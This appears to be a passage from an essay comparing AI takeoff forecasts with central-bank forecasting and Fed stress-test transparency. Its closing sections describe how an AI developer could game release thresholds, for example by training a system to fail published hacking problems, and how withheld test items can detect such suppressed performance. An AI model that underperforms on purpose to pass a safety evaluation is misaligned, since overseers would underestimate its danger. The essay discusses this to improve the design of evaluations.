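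When the authors began writing in 2024, they set the arrival of AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median estimate. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. They considered delaying the whole story by a year, but this would have taken a lot of extra work and changed none of its implications, so they noted the difference in a footnote instead. Kokotajlo also mentioned it online and in an interview, and later said he hadn't expected people to make so much of it.

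An invented set of probabilities shows how both statements can be true.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 22% | 37% |
| 2028 | 16% | 53% |
| 2029 | 10% | 63% |
| 2030 or later | 37% | 100% |

The mode for AGI's arrival is 2027 and the median is 2028, with a 63% chance that it arrives after 2027. If the late arrivals came in 2045 on average, the mean would be about 2034. A journalist could call any of the three the forecast. The three years differ so much because AGI can't arrive much earlier than next year but could arrive decades later.

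The Bank of England has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its central forecast is a mode. For years it also published a mean, which was higher than the mode whenever the committee skewed the inflation fan chart upwards, though it did at least label both figures. Bernanke wanted the Bank to drop the mean because so little analysis supported the skew.

AI 2027 took its compute forecast directly into the scenario but used its timelines model, which titotal criticised, mostly to check dates the authors had already chosen. The timelines model did not produce the headline date, though some readers assumed that the models had generated the story. One author estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. It still had some influence, because the authors would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

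The dates have since moved later and then earlier again. In November 2026 the group's filtered simulations gave a median of February 2027 for AI that can replace all human AI researchers. The year in the 2025 title was one author's most likely year for AGI, not a median for this milestone, so the similar dates don't mean that the forecast stayed the same.

### Scoring a forecast

Central banks usually score their forecasts by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 percentage points give √(18/3), or about 2.4, which is more than their average of 2 because squaring gives the largest error more weight. Bernanke calculated this score for forecasts of inflation one year ahead.

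| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

The Bank of England's typical error grew sevenfold, but outsiders forecasting the same number did no better, and their errors rose and fell almost exactly with the Bank's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had stayed accurate relative to common benchmarks. These comparisons show that the Bank wasn't unusually bad at forecasting, but they don't show that its methods or the outsiders' were sound, since all the forecasters could have made the same mistake.

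A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't build a record like this, because it has only one outcome, which may be decades away. In its survey of earlier methods, the AI Futures Project judged that forecasters who compared computers with the human brain had a surprisingly good record, but only one of the dates it lists for them has passed. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he changed his date to 2040. The other dates look good because they are close to when many people now expect AGI, so they have been checked only against other forecasts.

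Forecasters can score their intermediate predictions before the final outcome is known. When the group reviewed its AI 2027 model in December 2025, it found that time horizons had grown more slowly than the model's median parameters implied, which accounted for about 0.6 years of the delay in its forecast. This comparison used the 80% time horizon and left out the 50% version, on which the group noted that the newest system, Claude Opus 4.5, had done well. Forecasters who score their own predictions have to choose the measure, and in this case the choice affected the result.

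In November 2026 the error ran the other way, when the group concluded that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by an amount to which its August model had given less than a 4% chance. For a prediction of this kind, scorers often use the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 4% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a 30% forecast would have scored 0.49. One bad score proves little, since one in 25 events with a 4% chance should happen. Also, nobody measured the outcome directly, a problem that central banks seldom face to the same degree. If the speed-up was at the low end of METR's range, the event didn't happen and the forecast was excellent.

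Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts from a much wider group in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Professional forecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

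Bernanke called repeated misses in the same direction a particularly strong sign that forecasters should rethink their model. By that standard, most AI forecasters should rethink theirs. But their errors over 18 months come from a single episode, much like the inflation surge, and are not independent. Forecasters who respond by bringing every date forward could overshoot, as the original AI 2027 model seems to have done on time horizons.

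### GATE's default path

GATE's default settings also erred towards fast growth. The unadjusted run gave 23% growth in 2027, which nobody can check yet because the year hasn't started. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode from soon after the model came out, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of this at around one in a thousand. They argued that growth this fast would have to reach housing, mining and cleaning as well as software.

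A rough calculation supports them. If nine-tenths of the world economy grew by 3% in a year, the remaining tenth would have to triple for total growth to reach 23%.

The early part of GATE's projected path has already proved wrong. The model's planner puts a fifth of world output into AI straight away, but actual spending has been nowhere close to that, and world growth has stayed in low single digits. This counts heavily against the planner and much less against the rest of the model, because Epoch AI could still be right about how much automation a given amount of compute would produce. GATE's results are conditional, as the Bank of England's furlough forecast was, and in both cases people repeated the number more widely than the condition.

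### Keeping a record of adjustments

A forecaster can avoid most of these confusions by publishing a short ledger with each forecast. This one is invented.

| Entry | Change | Median date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw run, version 3.2 of the model | | September 2030 | |
| Undiscovered mistakes | 14 months later | November 2031 | Errors in the last version made its dates too early |
| Shortage of training data | 6 months later | May 2032 | Not in the equations |
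| Private information | 4 months earlier | January 2032 | Confidential, to be reviewed in March |
| Published forecast | | January 2032 | |

The forecaster should state in the ledger whether the dates are medians or modes, and keep old versions online with their dates. She can publish the size and direction of an adjustment even if the evidence for it is confidential. If an entry stays the same through several versions, she should probably build it into the equations, as Bernanke advised for wages.

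She can then score the raw run and the published forecast separately. If the event came in June 2031, the date from the raw run would have been nine months too early and the published date seven months too late. Without the private information, the published date would have been 11 months too late, so including it reduced the error by four months.

Bernanke suggested dividing up an error more finely by rerunning an old forecast with its assumptions replaced by what actually happened. Suppose a bank forecast inflation of 3% and it reached 7%. If the same model and judgements give 5.5% with the actual energy prices, wrong energy prices explain 2.5 points of the four-point error. If staff then remove the judgements and get 5.1%, the judgements had brought the forecast 0.4 points closer to actual inflation. A takeoff modeller could do the same every year with the compute that companies actually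 bought.

To find out whether her adjustments help without waiting for full automation, she needs predictions that come due every few months, such as next spring's time horizons or a company's spending on chips, each with the model's raw figure and her adjusted one. Ten or twenty of these would begin to show whether her judgement improves on the model, at least over the short periods in which central bankers' judgement has done best.

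## When publishing a model changes behaviour

If the US Federal Reserve publishes the equations behind its stress tests, banks can study them and change what they own. A forecaster who publishes a ledger of her adjustments doesn't have this problem, because the ledger doesn't change what she is forecasting. The Fed's governors disagree about how much to publish. In effect, they disagree about whether banks should be able to read a stress test in advance, as people can read a law, or should be kept from seeing it, as students are with an exam.

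Publication can also change behaviour for the better. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was then at the Treasury, describes the first American stress test, during the 2009 financial crisis. Investors couldn't tell which banks were sound, so they assumed the worst. Officials estimated how much 19 large institutions would lose in a deeper recession and published the results for each one. They told ten of the institutions to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine found private investors within six months. The government was ready to supply capital itself, so publication was only part of the reason they succeeded.

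### From projected losses to required capital

A bank's capital ratio is roughly its shareholders' equity divided by its assets, with each asset weighted by risk. Treasury bonds count for nothing, most mortgages for half their value and most corporate loans for all of it. Since 2020 the Fed has used the stress test to set part of the ratio each large bank must maintain, the stress capital buffer. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

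buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. In the Fed's hypothetical recession the ratio falls to 9%, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. On top of a fixed minimum of 4.5%, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.6%, or $36 billion, which is the 3-point fall plus the dividends. If the Fed revised a model and projected another $5 billion of losses, the buffer would rise to $41 billion, ignoring tax. The buffer cannot go below 2.5%, however. If the ratio fell by only 1.6 points, the formula would give 2.2%, so the buffer would be set at 2.5% and an even more lenient model would not reduce it.

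### The lawsuit and the new rules

The Fed used to describe the structure of its stress-test models and list the most important variables, but it didn't publish the full equations. Bank trade groups sued in December 2024, objecting that the Fed was setting binding requirements with models and scenarios that outsiders had been unable to comment on. The Fed had promised changes that month, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of the banks' case. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her criticising the test's limited transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and lack of a meaningful way to appeal.

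The Fed published its proposals in October 2025. A staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), describes the main ones:

- The Fed would publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, with its assumptions, its limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered.
- It would invite comment before making any material change, meaning one that moved a single bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average by at least 0.1.
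- It would publish each year's scenarios for comment around 15 October and settle them by 15 February.
- It would explain how staff choose the paths of seven more variables, such as share prices and bond yields.

For the trillion-dollar bank, 0.2 points is $2 billion, so the Fed could still make modest changes without asking first. The proposals also moved the date of the balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September, so banks would still see the scenarios only after that date, too late to rearrange their loans for that year's test.

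In September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the reforms by 6 votes to 1, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two test results. Banks with large trading operations will also face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about 50%, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese report on the vote.

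Averaging alone could produce that reduction. Each new result moves a two-year average by half the difference between that result and the one it replaces. If results vary randomly from year to year, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. The 50% figure is therefore not evidence that publishing the models makes requirements more stable. Averaging also delays the response to real danger. If the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio rose from 3 points to 5 and stayed there, the buffer would rise by only one point in the first year.

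The trade groups have since decided to withdraw their lawsuit, according to *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), an early December report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

### Gaming the test

Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, had set out ten objections a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). His strongest evidence is about banks gaming the stress test. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the hedges would have become far too expensive to keep renewing. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode shows that banks will game a test when they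 can, but also that they could do it without seeing the full equations.

With the equations, banks could game the model in subtler ways. Suppose the Fed's published model projects losses of 3% on one type of loan and 6% on another, while a bank's own analysts expect 7% and 6%. If the bank moves $100 billion from the second type to the first, the Fed's projection of its losses falls by $3 billion, while its analysts' projection rises by $1 billion. Barr complained that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate how much capital requirements would fall as a result.

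Gaming can also make an accurate model inaccurate. The economist Robert Lucas made this point more generally in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A model estimated from past data describes how people behaved under past policies, and they may behave differently once they know the policy has changed. In his time, data seemed to show that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. If a government tried this systematically, workers would come to expect the inflation and demand higher wages, and the gain in jobs would disappear.

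The Lucas critique applies to the 3% loss rate in the example. The Fed might have estimated it correctly from decades in which banks had no special reason to make those loans. Once the model is public, banks compete to make more of those loans and accept weaker borrowers. Losses in the next recession might then be 5%, while the published coefficient is still 3%. Outsiders could check the Fed's code and data and find no mistakes.

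### Slow revision, one-sided comments and uniform models

Barr also expects public comment to slow revisions, so that the test falls behind as banks invent new products. He points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies whose supervisory stress test became formulaic before 2008 and missed their growing risks. This is good evidence that a rigid test can fail badly, though the Fed's new process still allows changes every year. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) asked whether the Fed should write the models into its regulations, which would be a more rigid arrangement.

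In February 2026 the Fed proposed to leave banks' buffers at their existing levels while it considered the reforms. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze is weaker evidence for his prediction than it looks, because the Fed still ran a test that year and could have used the results to set new buffers, as Barr wanted. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the test projected the smallest fall in capital since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower on average, so the freeze left requirements out of date but probably didn't weaken them.

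Barr expected comments to push the models towards lower losses, because banks would object to equations that overstate their losses and keep quiet about those that understate them. He thought this had already begun. By his figures, changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. Fed staff replied that changes to the revenue models would largely offset the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, partly because the new revenue models rely on figures from the banking industry, which would have a reason to make those figures more optimistic.

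Banks have an incentive to push for a weaker test, but there is little evidence so far that comments weaken it. The $115 billion estimate is for changes the Fed proposed before it received comments on them. Counting the worse of two market shocks makes the test stricter than using either one alone. People outside the banks also study the test. The Levy Economics Institute criticised it as too lenient because in its scenario interest rates fall during a recession. A recession with high inflation and high interest rates could hurt banks in ways the test doesn't measure. But banks can afford to pay many more people to write comments than a research institute can.

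Barr's "model monoculture" is the danger that banks neglect their own risk models and manage themselves to do well under the Fed's. They might then all buy the assets for which the Fed's models project the smallest losses, and suffer losses together. Aiken and colleagues accepted that publication could contribute to this. Neither they nor Barr gave an example, so it remains a plausible prediction. If it came true, the banks' models would share many of their errors, and 32 models might provide little more information than two.

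Barr rightly warns that the decision to publish is hard to reverse. If publication turned out badly, banks would still know the equations, so the Fed would have to build substantially different models.

### The case for publication

The majority's case is partly about fairness. When the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the proposals, Bowman said the Fed should not set capital requirements in a way "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". Two other governors, Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller, expected greater openness to increase confidence in the test, according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Miran also expected comments to improve the test over time. The staff added that investors could judge banks' risks better.

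Banks mainly wanted predictability. If a bank can calculate how a new line of business will affect its buffer, it can price loans accordingly and doesn't need to hold spare capital in case the test goes badly. Barr sees that spare capital as useful protection in a crisis. Both sides seem to expect banks to hold less of it when they can predict the test, but they disagree about whether that is desirable.

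Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions of the final rules came from outside comments. It is too early to say whether such comments have made the loss estimates more accurate, and only a severe recession would test this fully.

Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed would set buffers by a fixed, public rule and use stress tests to look for weaknesses, with several scenarios and models it could change quickly. He argued that this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. He accepted that a fixed rule would fit individual banks less well, and wanted the Fed to keep the power to impose a special requirement on an unusually risky one. Banks would know how their capital requirements were set without seeing the stress-test models, but tests with no automatic consequences might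 be easier to ignore.

### When a public forecast crowds out better information

Publishing a forecast can do harm even if nobody tries to game it. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin imagined people who each want to act on the truth but also want to act like everyone else. An investor, for example, cares what a company is worth and also what other investors will pay for it. Each person has some private information, and everyone sees the same public forecast. The forecast is a better guide to what other people will do, because they have all seen it too, so people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. The share of weight they give it is:

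weight on the forecast = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

- α (alpha) is the precision of the public forecast, which is 1 divided by its average squared error.
- β (beta) is the precision of each person's private information.
- r is how much people care about matching each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they care about nothing else).

The table uses an r of 0.75. The last column gives the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth. This average is 1 if there is no public forecast.

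| Precision of forecast, compared with private information | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| One-eighth | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| Half | 33% | 67% | 1 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Four times | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

A forecast that is an eighth as precise as private information makes people's actions a third less accurate by this measure, even though it contains real information. Warning people that the forecast is unreliable wouldn't help, because everyone in the model already knows exactly how unreliable it is.

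But the harm occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. If r is 0.5 or below, any public forecast is better than none, and a forecast at least as precise as private information helps at any value of r. In 2006 the economist Lars Svensson argued that the model therefore supports openness at central banks, because their forecasts are unlikely to be far less precise than private information. This defence is weaker for AI, because a small nonprofit may know much less about unreleased systems than the people building them, yet thousands of investors and officials may read the same date in its forecast.

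### Takeoff forecasts that affect takeoff

A takeoff forecast can also change the future it describes, and so look wrong because people believed it. Suppose full automation needs 4 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and hardware and software each add 0.4 a year. A modeller therefore forecasts full automation in five years. If investors believe her and buy enough chips to raise the contribution from hardware to 0.6, automation arrives in four. If governments respond by limiting compute instead, it arrives later than she said.

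GATE partly allows for forecasts changing behaviour because its planner considers the future when investing, but users of METR's model have to decide separately whether the forecast would change the growth of compute. A modeller can reduce the problem by publishing dates for several investment paths, then scoring the date for the path closest to what happened.

Developers might also react to each other. If two companies read that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead of several years, each has a reason to test less. Both might instead accept a common limit because of the same forecast, since each would know the other had seen it. These effects are plausible, but there is no evidence for them as direct as the banks' recession hedges, and companies have many other reasons to race.

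### Aiming at a release threshold

A risk model that decides whether a developer may release an AI system is much closer to a stress test. The developer profits from a low risk estimate, just as a bank profits from low projected losses. Suppose a developer may release a system without extra safeguards if the system solves fewer than 20 of 40 published hacking problems. The developer could train the system to refuse or fail those particular problems. The system's score would fall, but criminals might find it as helpful as before. A modeller who had used earlier systems to estimate the link between scores and damage would underestimate the danger, for the reason Lucas gave.

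Legal thresholds for training compute create a similar incentive. A developer that expects to need just over 10²⁵ operations can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The system will be almost as capable, and so probably almost as risky.

A safety margin helps against honest errors. The Fed makes cautious assumptions partly because its stress test ignores how trouble spreads between banks. But if the margin is public, a developer can aim for the lower threshold, just as it would have aimed for the original one.

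### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, both require developers to disclose information about risk. Signing the European code is voluntary and lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The duties below apply in the EU to models that the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risks, and in California to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

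| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | The probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words | An assessment of catastrophic risk, with no set format |
| Who receives the details | The EU's AI Office, in a report on each model | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The company's safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results |
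| Permitted redactions | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Material that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

Californian developers who remove information from a published framework or model report must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. Readers should therefore be able to see roughly what is missing, as METR's readers could with Anthropic's redactions. The summaries for the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law.

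Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires developers to publish a probability of catastrophe. A developer could comply with SB 53 by stating in words that a risk is low, without giving a figure that outsiders could compare with later events. The European code requires more forecasting. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and justify the estimate by stating its assumptions and uncertainties. This is close to a small takeoff forecast from each company, though the AI Office sees the full version and the public may see only a summary.

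### Who gets to see what

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. Anyone estimating the damage from AI-assisted hacking would want to know how serious those weaknesses are, but a published explanation could help attackers use them. A company has a weaker case for withholding commercial secrets, such as staffing or compute figures, because they might help its rivals but wouldn't help attackers. It could often publish a range instead.

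Full publication lets the most people look for mistakes, including people no institution would have thought to invite. Outsiders found the faulty Uzbek data and the averaging error in the AI 2027 model this way. Full publication suits forecasts better than it suits release tests, because nobody can lower the risk of a takeoff, or make it look lower, by studying a forecast's equations.

Vetted reviewers can examine hazardous or secret evidence without releasing it. Banks already give the Fed detailed loan data that the public never sees. But readers have to trust the reviewers, and a developer may choose them or control what they publish, as Anthropic partly did with METR. A developer would have less control if a regulator chose the reviewers and received their unredacted report. A few reviewers can still all miss the same problem, so they don't fully replace public criticism.

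The remaining option is to publish the method while withholding the test items. For a hacking test, the public would see the scoring rules, the equation that converts scores into expected damage and a few sample problems, but not the problems used in the actual test. This resembles the Fed's old practice, except that the Fed also withheld most of its equations. Outsiders could criticise the equation's functional form and parameters without learning how to pass the test. They couldn't check whether the hidden problems were good, so vetted reviewers would have to do that.

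Testers can also detect gaming by withholding some problems. Suppose a system solves 30 of 100 published problems and 55 of 100 hidden ones of similar difficulty. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests, so the developer has probably suppressed the system's performance on the published problems, deliberately or not. The check works only while the hidden problems stay secret, so testers need new ones to replace any they publish.
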